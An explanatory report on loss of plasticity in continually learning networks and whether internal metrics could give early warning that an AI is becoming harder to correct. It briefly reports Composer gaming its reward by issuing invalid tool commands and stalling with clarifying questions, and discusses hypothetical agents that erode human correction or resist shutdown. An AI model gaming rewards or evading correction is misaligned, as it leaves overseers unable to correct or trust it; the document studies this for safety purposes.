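# Internal metrics as early warnings that a continually learning AI is becoming harder to correct

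## Why a system that keeps learning might become harder to correct

Continual learning means training a model further as its data and tasks change, without starting again from scratch. Developers of most AI products instead train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, then make later changes through new versions. A model that keeps learning after release can keep up with new software, customers or rules, but its developers then depend on further training still working. After long training on changing data, neural networks can lose part of their ability to learn anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. In a deployed system, that loss could make it harder for developers to train away a harmful habit. Researchers have proposed several measurements of a network's internals as signs of this decline. It is an open question whether those measurements could also give early warning that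 a system is becoming harder to correct.

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction opposite the gradient: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training.

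*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper in favour of letting deployed systems keep learning, describes a small network with one input, one output and 32 units between them, which makes 64 weights. If the step size shrinks to zero, the weights settle on fixed values, but if it never reaches zero, they keep changing for as long as data arrive, and the network is a continual learner.

The same toy example can show one way a network loses its ability to learn. Suppose its units use ReLU, and one of them starts outputting zero on every input in the data. As Liu and Mou (2026) point out in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, the unit's gradient is then also zero, so gradient steps no longer change its weights. The network still has 64 weights, but it trains like one with 62 until the inputs change enough to make the unit's output nonzero again.

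### Loss of plasticity and forgetting

Liu and Mou also give a clear example of a network losing its ability to learn. They trained a four-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, with the true labels replaced by random ones. They drew new random labels for each task and kept them fixed until the next, so every task was pure memorisation and no harder than the one before. Without countermeasures, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training images at first, but after 50 tasks it did no better than chance. Since the same network had mastered the first task, the decline must come from what the earlier training did to its weights.

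Catastrophic forgetting is a different failure from losing the ability to learn. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. A prediction model there has to learn each new configuration and stay accurate on the older ones still in operation. If it masters the newest but starts to misjudge an old one, it has forgotten, though it may be learning as well as ever. In the digit experiment, by contrast, the network doesn't need to remember the old random labels, and a healthy one has to overwrite them to fit the new ones.

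Researchers have studied forgetting for longer than loss of plasticity. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), earlier papers had hinted at loss of plasticity, but none had demonstrated it directly in continual learning. The 2023 paper did so with thousands of image-recognition tasks. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) allows that the loss may be temporary, with a network entering a region where training is slow and later leaving it.

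It is less clear how much of this to expect outside the laboratory, because the usual experiments switch tasks abruptly. When Liu and Mou blended each set of random labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect throughout, whereas with abrupt switching it dropped markedly after about 20 tasks. They conclude that standard benchmarks may overstate the problem, since most real-world change is gradual. This is reassuring about everyday learning but less so about corrections, because a developer who discovers a dangerous fault wants to change the behaviour quickly, which is closer to an abrupt switch than to gradual change. Phasing in the correction might help if the fault doesn't need to be fixed immediately.

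### Fitting new data without generalising

A network can also fail to learn in a less obvious way, by fitting the new examples without learning anything that applies to other cases. This is a failure of generalisation, which is performance on cases that the training did not include, rather than of trainability, which is only how far further training steps reduce the loss on a given task.

Random labels cannot test generalisation, because they contain no rule to discover. Liu and Mou therefore devised a cipher in which each output letter depends on the current and previous input letters, under a secret scheme that changes with every task. They trained a modified version of T5-small, a small language model, on one cipher after another. By the 50th task, its score on unseen text, a measure of overlap with the right answer, had fallen to 20%. In a gentler test, where each task rearranged the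 pixels of images differently, a simpler network lost only about 10% of its test accuracy over 100 tasks. A low score on unseen text could mean either that the model failed to fit the new cipher or that it memorised the training examples, so researchers also need the training score to tell which happened.

A network that cannot update will not generalise from new data, but *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that a network may still update and fail to transfer what it learns. The field's terminology obscures this difference. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, for example, uses "plasticity" and "trainability" interchangeably, so a published result about plasticity is often only a result about training loss. The difference is serious for safety because an assistant could fit a corrective dataset perfectly, learning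 to refuse all hundred dangerous requests in it, and still grant a dangerous request that is worded slightly differently.

### Correctability and corrigibility

Corrective training is further training meant to remove an unwanted behaviour or add a desired one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives three reasons why a released system may need it. The developers may have specified the goal badly, as when rewarding a chatbot for user approval makes it sycophantic. The system may misapply its training in unfamiliar conditions. The developers may also change their minds about what they want.

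Correctability is how much a fixed amount of corrective training changes a system's behaviour in ways that generalise and last. To compare two checkpoints, a developer would train both on the same corrective examples for the same number of gradient steps, test them on cases not in those examples, and test them again after ordinary training had resumed.

Cursor, which makes programming tools, has described correcting a system that learns from its users. Its coding agent, Composer, receives rewards based on how people respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the training process at first discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the bad reward. The engineers fixed the problem by counting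 invalid commands as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not report how much training the fix took, which is what matters for correctability. The fix did require a network that could still learn from the revised reward.

Correctability is easy to confuse with corrigibility, an older idea about whether a system is willing to be corrected. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. A system might accept every update and leave its off switch alone, yet change very little under training because its weights no longer respond well. Another might have excellent plasticity and use its abilities to evade correction. Counts of inactive units are relevant to the first problem but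 offer no obvious help with the second.

Corrigibility and loss of plasticity are related in one respect. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the 2015 conditions for corrigibility, one of which is that the agent preserves its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it evolves. An agent that let its capacity to be corrected decay would seem not to meet that condition. But the condition concerns what the agent tends to do, and a network can lose plasticity without any agent choosing it.

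### The argument from teachability

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, make the most direct case that lost plasticity is a safety problem. They argue that safety tests measure only what a system does now, on a finite set of cases, so a system can pass them all while the conditions that would let people correct it later wear away. They want to protect a property they call teachability. An agent that can alter how it learns is teachable, within specified conditions of use, if it can still incorporate new information from people into its internal hypotheses and its decisions after any permitted series of self-modifications. This information includes corrective feedback, revised constraints and changed goals.

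The simplest example from Wang and colleagues is a learner with two sources of feedback, the reward for its task and correction from people. At first it learns from both. It then gradually edits its own update rule until correction carries almost no weight. It keeps improving at its task and the update procedure still runs, but the same amount of correction changes it less each time. Wang and colleagues use the term structural incorrigibility for a system that has become uncorrectable through such a loss of capacity, without hostile intent. In reply to the objection that a system which receives regular updates must remain correctable, they argue that running an update does not guarantee that the correction takes effect.

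The argument is mainly conceptual, although in a small synthetic experiment correction was slightly less effective after prolonged optimisation. It concerns agents that rewrite their own learning machinery, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such agents may even have an incentive to become less teachable. Very little of this applies to an ordinary network whose engineers set the update rule from outside. The more modest observation that a test of present behaviour does not measure the response to future training still applies. Wang and colleagues also say that networks that cannot modify themselves can lose plasticity.

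Wang and colleagues worry about a model whose capacity outgrows the supply of corrective data. Such a model can learn a correction as a special case and leave its general policy unchanged. This is the opposite of the usual picture of plasticity loss, in which a network has too little working capacity because many of its units are inactive. Both kinds of network resist correction, but a metric that counts inactive units would detect only the second.

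### What a warning metric has to predict

Developers could measure correctability directly. Wang and colleagues propose applying a fixed batch of corrective examples and recording how far the system's behaviour moves. That means a training run for each test, and a choice of fault to correct before anyone knows which faults will arise. An internal metric that needed only a pass over some data could be far cheaper. To work as a warning it has to hold through three links:

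1. The metric predicts general trainability, so that checkpoints with worse readings really do learn new tasks less well.
2. General trainability predicts the uptake of corrective data.
3. Uptake produces a change in behaviour that generalises and lasts.

Researchers have mostly studied the link between internal metrics and trainability, and even there the theory is unsettled. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, lists measurable symptoms including inactive units, features that collapse into fewer independent directions, growing weights and faulty gradients. But it concludes that nobody can predict which environments will cause severe plasticity loss.

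Trainability could overstate or understate corrective uptake. The two-source learner above would score well on any new task that came with a reward, yet would still ignore correction. A network that can no longer memorise thousands of new labels might need only a small update to refuse one kind of request. Corrective datasets are often small and push against behaviour that earlier training rewarded, so a benchmark of unrelated new tasks may be a poor measure of how well a system takes up correction.

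Safety training now comes last, just before release. In a continual learner, ordinary training continues afterwards, so safety training loses what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, calls its "last-mover advantage". The later training may gradually undo a correction. This would be a form of forgetting, and a very plastic network could be especially prone to it.

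Uncertainty compounds along the chain. Suppose, for illustration, that each link were linear, with a correlation of 0.7, and that each quantity influenced later ones only through the next one. The correlation between the metric and lasting change would then be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. A metric that predicts trainability fairly well could therefore predict correction poorly.

### Plasticity lets bad data in too

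Plasticity makes a system easier to correct, but it also makes unwanted changes easier, so more plasticity is not always better. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, the assistant learns that giving in pleases people, and it gradually refuses less, even though no one is attacking it.

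That scenario is hypothetical, but Composer did something similar. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed and changed the reward. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could also feed harmful material to a learning system one piece at a time, which is harder to catch than a whole dataset passing through a filter.

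The obvious alternative to continual learning is to freeze the model, so that testers can examine a fixed system at length and catalogue its failures. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world keeps changing, so a frozen system either degrades or needs people to retrain it, and both carry risks. They add that a continual learner could adapt to new safety rules without a new training run. Their argument is more convincing for a robot whose joints wear out than for a model's refusal to help with weapons, because the right answer to such requests hardly changes from year to year.

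Unlike freezing a network, though, loss of plasticity does not preserve what the network has learned. The digit network's accuracy fell to chance as training continued. A system in that condition could lose good behaviour that would then be hard to restore.

A developer would want a network that responds readily to vetted corrections and slowly to everything else. Wang and colleagues propose something close to this, a "plasticity reserve" of adaptable capacity that ordinary training cannot affect. They accept that it would reduce performance somewhat and compare it to braking distance. A general metric, such as the number of inactive units, cannot show whether a network has this selective plasticity, because its value is the same whether the next batch of data is a correction or an attack.

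### How far systems that learn after release are in use

At the start of 2026, this concern was largely hypothetical for the largest language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that January that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. But their developers do collect feedback and fine-tune new versions, so the same problem could develop more slowly over a long series of releases built on the same weights.

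Narrower systems have gone further. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Behdin and colleagues report that one and a half to two hours pass between releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update. In 2021, the ride company Lyft introduced a method for matching drivers to passengers that updates itself from the results. Lyft says the method brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year, though its researchers also remarked that an algorithm that can update itself is difficult to trust.

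Much of what companies now sell as continual learning does not change the model's weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 industry commentary, counts more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business. It predicts that cheaper methods, such as stored memories and revised instructions, will spread first, and describes routine weight updates as a harder step that raises questions of trust. A system that only adds to its notes does not risk losing plasticity in the sense used here.

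Composer is the clearest case of a large model whose weights change while it is in use. Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, or about 1,750 a year at that pace, although a new major version may start from different weights, which would stop the changes from accumulating. Before each release, engineers test the checkpoint to make sure its performance has not slipped. The tests that Jackson and colleagues describe measure what the model can do at the time, but not how well it would respond to correction.

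## What the proposed warning metrics measure

Cursor's engineers could measure a Composer checkpoint's plasticity when they test it, because the proposed metrics need only a saved checkpoint and, in most cases, a sample of data. Weight norm needs no data. Dormant-unit counts, feature rank and tangent-kernel rank need inputs, such as images or prompts. Hessian rank, sharpness and a gradient-based measure called GraMa also need labels, which are the answers the network should give. For a chatbot, the label for a prompt is the reply its developers want.

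*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) calls a metric label-agnostic if it ignores labels. Trainability depends on the labels, because they help to determine the loss. Suppose developers want to correct a model that answers a set of dangerous requests by training it to refuse them. The requests are the inputs and the refusals are the labels. A label-agnostic metric cannot show whether the model would learn to refuse those requests more easily than to answer them in more detail.

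### Dormant units

A unit's activity is the absolute value of its output, averaged over a sample of inputs. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide this by the average for the unit's layer:

score of a unit = (mean activity of the unit) ÷ (average of the mean activities in its layer)

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. The metric is the percentage of units that are dormant.

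For example, a layer of four units might have mean activities of 4, 3, 0.99 and 0.01. Dividing each by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.495 and 0.005. At a threshold of 0.01, only the last unit is dormant, which is a quarter of the layer. At 0.5, half the layer would be dormant, and at zero, none of it would be. Sokar and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.1 for different purposes, so a reported percentage of dormant units is hard to interpret without its threshold.

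Because the score is relative, it can change when the unit itself does not. If the first unit's activity rose from 4 to 400, the layer's average would rise to 101. The third unit's score would then drop to about 0.0098, below the 0.01 threshold, so it would count as dormant even though its output had not changed. If every unit's activity fell a thousandfold, no score would change.

Sokar and colleagues describe the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but their formula makes them average 1. If an engineer followed the description instead of the formula, the average score in a layer of 512 units would be about 0.002, and a unit with average activity would be classified as dormant at a threshold of 0.01.

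Some researchers count dead units instead. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) call a ReLU unit dead if it outputs zero on every one of 2,000 random images at the start of a new task. In another experiment, they count units active less than 1% of the time. A unit that responded to one image in 200 would be inactive by the 1% rule but almost certainly not dead by the first. If its rare responses were strong enough, it would not be dormant either.

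All these counts take little compute because they need only one forward pass, in which the network processes the inputs without any training, and a running average for each unit. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues used 10,000 inputs. None of the counts uses labels.

Dormancy is most clearly linked to impaired learning in dead ReLU units, which get no gradient. The link is weaker for units that are quiet but not dead. The gradient on a weight leading out of a unit is proportional to the unit's output, so a quiet unit's outgoing weights change slowly under plain gradient descent. But inputs that activate the unit can still change its incoming weights. A quiet unit may also be specialised. A unit that responds only to one kind of dangerous request, for example, would look dormant on a sample of everyday prompts.

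A high score doesn't guarantee that a unit can learn, either. Tanh, another common activation function, maps every sum to between −1 and 1. A tanh unit stuck near 1 is highly active, but hardly any gradient passes through it. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* describes a subtler fault, in which a ReLU unit's sum is positive for every input, so the unit passes it on unchanged, as if it had no activation function. A count of dormant units would miss these "zombie units", and gradients still flow through them, but a network with too many of them can represent only simpler functions.

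### GraMa: gradients in place of activity

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, keep the form of the dormancy score but replace activity with the size of the gradient:

GraMa score of a unit = (mean gradient size at the unit) ÷ (average of the mean gradient sizes in its layer)

A unit is inactive if its GraMa score is at or below a threshold, which was 0.01 in most of the paper's experiments. If the four units in the earlier example have mean gradient sizes of 0.2, 0.0005, 0.1 and 0.0995, their GraMa scores are 2, 0.005, 1 and 0.995. At a threshold of 0.01, only the second unit is inactive, even though it has an activity of 3. The fourth unit is not inactive by GraMa, although it is dormant by the other measure.

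Training computes these gradients anyway, so GraMa adds very little computation to a training step. Computing it for a saved checkpoint takes a forward and a backward pass over labelled data. Liu and colleagues took these data from the current training batch. GraMa therefore does not use the next task's labels unless a developer computes it on corrective examples.

In simple ReLU networks, the two measures largely agree. Liu and colleagues prove that a unit with zero activity on the data also has a GraMa score of zero. Their proof uses the gradient at the unit's input, before the ReLU, but their printed formula uses the gradient at its output, which need not be zero for a dead unit, so it is worth checking which gradient a GraMa implementation uses. When they trained a plain ReLU network on a growing set of image classes, resetting the units selected by one measure improved accuracy about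 as much as resetting those selected by the other.

Liu and colleagues identify three features of more modern networks that make activity misleading:

- Residual networks send information along several branches and then merge them. The activity after the merger does not show what a unit in one branch contributed.
- Activation functions other than ReLU can output values near zero and still pass a gradient. Leaky ReLU, for example, gives negative sums a gentle slope instead of turning them into zero.
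- Normalisation layers shift and rescale the values in a layer, so a unit's value afterwards depends partly on the other units.

One test used BRO-net, a network with residual branches and normalisation, as it learned to make a simulated dog walk. The dormancy measure missed many units with weak gradients and selected many with strong ones. In another test, removing the units GraMa classed as inactive during training hardly affected performance, while removing the dormant units did more damage. This mainly shows which units the network was not using, rather than which could no longer learn. The experiments covered three types of network, often with only four runs per setting, and did not include large transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

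Normalisation can also help dead units recover. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dead ReLU unit still receives a small gradient if the normalisation comes before the ReLU, because the unit's sum affects the mean and spread that the layer uses to rescale its other units. Adam, a widely used training method that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, can turn this small gradient into a useful step. Recovery may be rare in practice, though. Liu and colleagues followed 1,000 units with low GraMa scores from early in training, and none later rose above the threshold.

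GraMa is also a relative score. If every gradient in a layer shrank a thousandfold, the scores would stay the same, even though plain gradient descent would almost stop changing that layer.

### Feature rank

Feature rank measures how much units duplicate one another, which they can do even when all of them are active. To compute it, researchers run a sample of inputs through the network and record the outputs of a hidden layer, usually the last, in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. They calculate the table's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the outputs extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Two units that always had the same output would together add only one direction.

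There are three common ways to turn the singular values into a single number:

- The entropy-based effective rank first converts each singular value into a share of the total, pᵢ = σᵢ ÷ (σ₁ + σ₂ + …). The rank is then exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), leaving out any shares that are zero. It equals the number of directions when all of them are equally strong, and it falls towards 1 as one direction comes to dominate.
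- The 99% rule on squared values counts how many of the largest singular values it takes for their squares to reach 99% of the total of all the squares.
- The 99% rule on plain values does the same without squaring.

The choice makes a large difference. Singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 0 have shares of 0.833, 0.083, 0.083 and 0, which give an entropy-based rank of about 1.76. Their squares add up to 102. The largest accounts for 98.0% of this and the largest two for 99.0196%, so the rule on squared values gives 2. The plain values add up to 12, of which the largest two make up only 91.7%, so the rule on plain values gives 3. The measures can also disagree about change:

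| Singular values | Entropy-based rank | 99% rule, squared values | 99% rule, plain values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10, 1, 1, 0 | 1.76 | 2 | 3 |
| 10, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.44 | 1 | 3 |

Between the last two rows, the weaker directions lose half their strength. The entropy-based rank falls by about a fifth, the rank under the squared rule falls by half, and the rank under the plain rule does not change. Whether an alarm goes off could therefore depend on which definition it uses.

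You can't tell from a metric's name which formula a paper uses. Dohare and colleagues use "effective rank" for the entropy formula in one experiment and "stable rank" for the 99% rule on plain values in others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) uses "effective rank" for the rule on plain values. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues report both the entropy version and the rule on squared values.

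Measuring feature rank takes a forward pass and then a calculation on the resulting table of activations, which is quick for a layer of a few thousand units. Dohare and colleagues measured it on 2,000 examples before each task. The rank cannot exceed the number of inputs, so a developer should compare checkpoints on the same sample.

Dohare and colleagues explain why a fall in rank might harm learning. Training on each task tends to end in a low-rank solution, which becomes the starting point for the next task. If many units add little information when the next task begins, there are fewer solutions the network can represent immediately, and the problem may worsen with every task. But they accept that low rank is not necessarily a fault, since gradient-based training seems to favour low-rank solutions. A network that has just mastered a simple task could have a low rank and still be able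 to learn new tasks well.

Feature rank is also computed without labels, so it can be high even when the features don't capture the distinction that a correction needs, such as the difference between a chemistry student's question and a request for help with a poison.

### Weight norm and the effective step size

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, written ‖θ‖. Dohare and colleagues use the average absolute weight instead. Two weights of 3 and −4 have a norm of 5 and an average absolute value of 3.5. The norm tends to be larger in networks with more weights, so it is useful for comparing checkpoints of one network but not networks of different sizes. Both measures need only the saved weights, so they take the least computation of the metrics, but they can't take the labels of a new task into account.

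Large weights can slow learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* warns that steady weight growth could make training unstable, because without normalisation the weights multiply the gradient as it passes back through the network. Dohare and colleagues add that large weights can leave the loss much more curved in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent. Very large weights can also saturate parts of a network, including the attention layers of a transformer, so a step of the same size changes the output less.

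In a layer with normalised outputs, the effect on the step size follows from simple algebra. Normalisation divides the layer's values by their spread. Doubling all the layer's weights doubles both the values and the spread, and the output stays the same. The direction of the weights therefore matters, but their overall length does not. Training still slows down, for the following reasons:

1. With weights twice as long, the same movement changes their direction by half as much. The gradient is therefore half as large: ∇L(2θ) = ½∇L(θ).
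2. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the step size η, so its step is half as long. The step is also being added to weights that are twice as long. Relative to the weights, it is a quarter of what it was.
3. Adam divides its step by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels the halving of the gradient. Its step is as long as before, but the weights are twice as long, so the relative step is half of what it was.

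van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derived the general rule. If weights w are α times as long as weights w′ in the same direction, a step of plain gradient descent on w is equivalent to a step on w′ with η/α² in place of η. The effective step size is therefore η/‖w‖² for plain gradient descent and η/‖w‖ for Adam. The rule for Adam is approximate, because the method adds a small constant when it divides by the gradient's size. A tenfold rise in the norm would cut the effective step to a hundredth under plain gradient descent and to a tenth under Adam.

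For example, suppose the weights and the gradient both have length 1 and η is 0.1. One step of plain gradient descent then turns the weights by about 5.7 degrees. If the weights had length 2, a gradient descent step would turn them by only 1.4 degrees. A step of the original length, as under Adam, would turn these longer weights by 2.9 degrees.

The weights in such a layer also tend to grow during training. Changing only the length of the weight vector w doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras's theorem, each step of plain gradient descent therefore increases ‖w‖² by the square of the step's length. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, can offset this growth. Van Laarhoven notes that without it, the norm can grow without limit and the effective step can fall towards zero.

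Lyle and colleagues tested the argument on a small image network that had to memorise random labels, which they replaced 500 times. The gradients of the network's outputs grew to unstable sizes as its weights grew, but shrank when the network used normalisation. Performance on later tasks fell in both cases. The researchers then rescaled the normalised network's weights to their original length after every task, which left its outputs unchanged, and the network kept learning as well as a new one. Because rescaling changed only the length of the weights, this is good evidence that the effective step caused the decline in that experiment.

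This slowdown is less alarming than units dying, because a developer could compensate for it. If the weights had doubled in length, quadrupling the learning rate η under plain gradient descent would restore the original step size relative to the weights. This is harder in practice because layers can grow at different rates and some, often including the last, have no normalisation after them. Layer normalisation also cancels a change of scale only when the layer's whole weight matrix scales by the same factor.

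Growth in the norm can even be helpful. Lyle and colleagues found that some agents learning a single task relied on the step size shrinking as the norm grew to learn finer details. A stable norm can be a bad sign, because the norm also levels off when a network stops learning. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* points out that a network whose units have all saturated no longer passes the gradients that would make its weights grow.

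### Curvature: the Hessian, its rank and sharpness

Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian contains the curvature in every direction. For a network with N weights, it is an N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss L, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

Suppose a network has four weights, a, b, c and d, and its loss is 5a² + ½b² + ½c². The eigenvalues of the Hessian are 10, 1, 1 and 0. The loss curves strongly along a and gently along b and c, and it doesn't depend on d.

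Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, which is 10 here, and it limits how large a training step can be. A step of plain gradient descent multiplies a by 1 − 10η, so if η is above 0.2, a moves further from its best value each time. With η at 0.1, a reaches its best value in one step, while b and c cover only a tenth of the remaining distance. If the sharpness rose to 100, η would have to be about ten times smaller, and b and c would learn about ten times more slowly. Programs can estimate sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, without writing out the whole matrix. Each multiplication takes a few times as much compute as a gradient.

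Hessian rank is the number of directions in which the loss is noticeably curved. Lewandowski and colleagues count these directions by applying the 99% rule to the singular values, which for a Hessian are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. This gives 3 in the example. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues apply the rule to the squared singular values, which gives 2.

Sharpness and Hessian rank depend on the labels because the loss does. Lewandowski and colleagues measure the rank at the start of a new task, when the data have changed but the weights have not. A developer could compute the rank on a corrective dataset before training on it, and the same checkpoint might have a different rank for each correction.

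Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that a network with fewer directions of curvature has fewer directions in which to explore and learn a new task. In the four-weight example, changing d has no effect. This explanation is incomplete, because a straight slope has no curvature, yet gradient descent can follow it easily. Their main evidence is that they saw curvature and plasticity decline together, and they say it is unclear what makes networks lose curvature.

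Computing the exact Hessian is feasible only for tiny networks, since a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore approximate it with GGᵀ, where each column of the matrix G is the gradient of the loss on one of M labelled examples. GGᵀ is as large as the Hessian, but GᵀG has the same nonzero eigenvalues and is only M × M. Each entry of GᵀG is the dot product of two examples' gradients, which measures how far the two examples push the weights in the same direction.

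Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues used 128 examples on their larger network, which gives a matrix of only 16,384 entries. The gradients take most of the computing resources. For a model with a billion weights, 128 gradients contain 128 billion numbers, although a program can process them in blocks.

The approximation's rank cannot exceed the number of examples, so Lewandowski and colleagues report it as a fraction of the maximum and look only at how it changes. The eigenvalues of GᵀG are never negative, so the approximation cannot represent directions in which the loss curves downwards. When they compared it with the exact Hessian on a small network, it was very accurate over the first few tasks, when the network began to lose plasticity. It became less accurate later but still followed the overall trend.

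The choice of 99% rule also has a larger effect on the approximation, because the eigenvalues of GᵀG are the squares of G's singular values. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 1, the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 1. The rule on plain values gives a rank of 2, but the rule on squared values gives 1 because it squares the eigenvalues again.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel is also a matrix of dot products between gradients, but they are gradients of the network's output and not of its loss, so it needs no labels. For a network with a single output f, the entry for two inputs x and x′ is

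K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This entry measures how much a small training step on x also changes the output for x′. If the entry is zero, the output for x′ stays almost the same.

Suppose f is a model's tendency to refuse, x is a dangerous request and x′ is a harmless one. If all four entries of the kernel are 1, its rank is 1 and every small training step moves both outputs by the same amount. Small steps could make the model refuse both requests more often, or both less often, but could not teach it to refuse only the dangerous one. If the two entries that link the requests were 0 instead, the rank would be 2 and training could adjust each output separately.

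*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* gives a formula that shows how labels affect training progress. For small steps, the squared error falls by an amount roughly proportional to rᵀKr, where K is the kernel and r is the list of errors (each output minus its label). With the kernel of ones, errors of 1 and 1 give 4, so training makes progress, but errors of 1 and −1 give 0, so it makes none. The kernel's rank depends only on K, although progress depends on both K and r.

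The same paper argues that a healthy kernel is especially important when labels keep changing, because a kernel that suited the old errors may not suit the new ones. It compared three networks that had lost plasticity in different ways. In all three, a training step on one input interfered with the outputs for others more than in a newly initialised network. This change in the kernel may therefore be a useful common symptom of faults with different causes.

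The computation uses an output gradient for each input. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* uses batches of 64 inputs, which give a 64 × 64 matrix. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues apply the 99% rule on squared values to the kernel of a very small network with two hidden layers of five units each. They left the kernel out for their ten-digit classifier because a network with ten outputs has ten gradients per input and its kernel is not directly comparable. The problem would be much greater in a language model, which has a separate output for each of the many thousands of word fragments it could produce next. Developers would have to select or combine outputs, and their choice would affect the rank.

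### The metrics compared

For each metric, the table gives the change that researchers usually treat as a warning. It leaves out optimization readiness, a newer metric that combines the strength and reliability of the gradient on the task to be learned.

| Metric | Warning direction | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant or dead units | More of them | Inputs; ignores labels | Low: one forward pass |
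| GraMa | More units with low scores | Inputs and labels, normally from current training and not from the new task | Very low during training; one forward and one backward pass for a saved checkpoint |
| Feature rank | Falls | Inputs; ignores labels | Low: one forward pass and the singular values of one table |
| Weight norm | Rises, though it can level off when units saturate | None; ignores labels | Very low: reads the saved weights |
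| Hessian rank | Falls at the start of a new task | Inputs and labels of the new task | Exact: feasible only for tiny networks. Approximate: one gradient per example, often for about 100 examples |
| Sharpness | Rises | Inputs and labels of the new task | Moderate: repeated multiplications by the Hessian |
| Tangent-kernel rank | Falls | Inputs; ignores labels | Moderate to high: one gradient per input and output |

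## Long training runs in which the metrics move as learning declines

The first evidence linking these metrics to learning came from long training runs. Researchers train a network on hundreds or thousands of tasks, record the metrics, and check whether they worsen as the network learns less well. This takes a lot of computation because each run is long and researchers have to repeat it under many settings. Dohare and colleagues estimated that it takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as training a single network, and in 2024 they considered a systematic study of large language models infeasible. Most of the early evidence therefore comes from small networks.

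### Thousands of image tasks

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* turned ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, into a sequence of 2,000 tasks. In each task, a network had to tell apart a different pair of object types, such as cats and houses. It trained on 600 pictures of each type, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 100 new pictures of each. The network kept its weights from task to task, except in the output layer, which the researchers reset every time. Because they drew the pairs at random, the later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones.

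Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. A linear network has no hidden layers, so by then the hidden layers were adding almost nothing. The decline began earliest with the largest of the three main step sizes, where the network did best on the first two tasks and then dropped below the linear network. With smaller steps, it improved for a while before declining. Accuracy was measured on new pictures, so the decline could reflect poorer generalisation as well as poorer trainability, but Dohare and colleagues attribute it largely to trainability.

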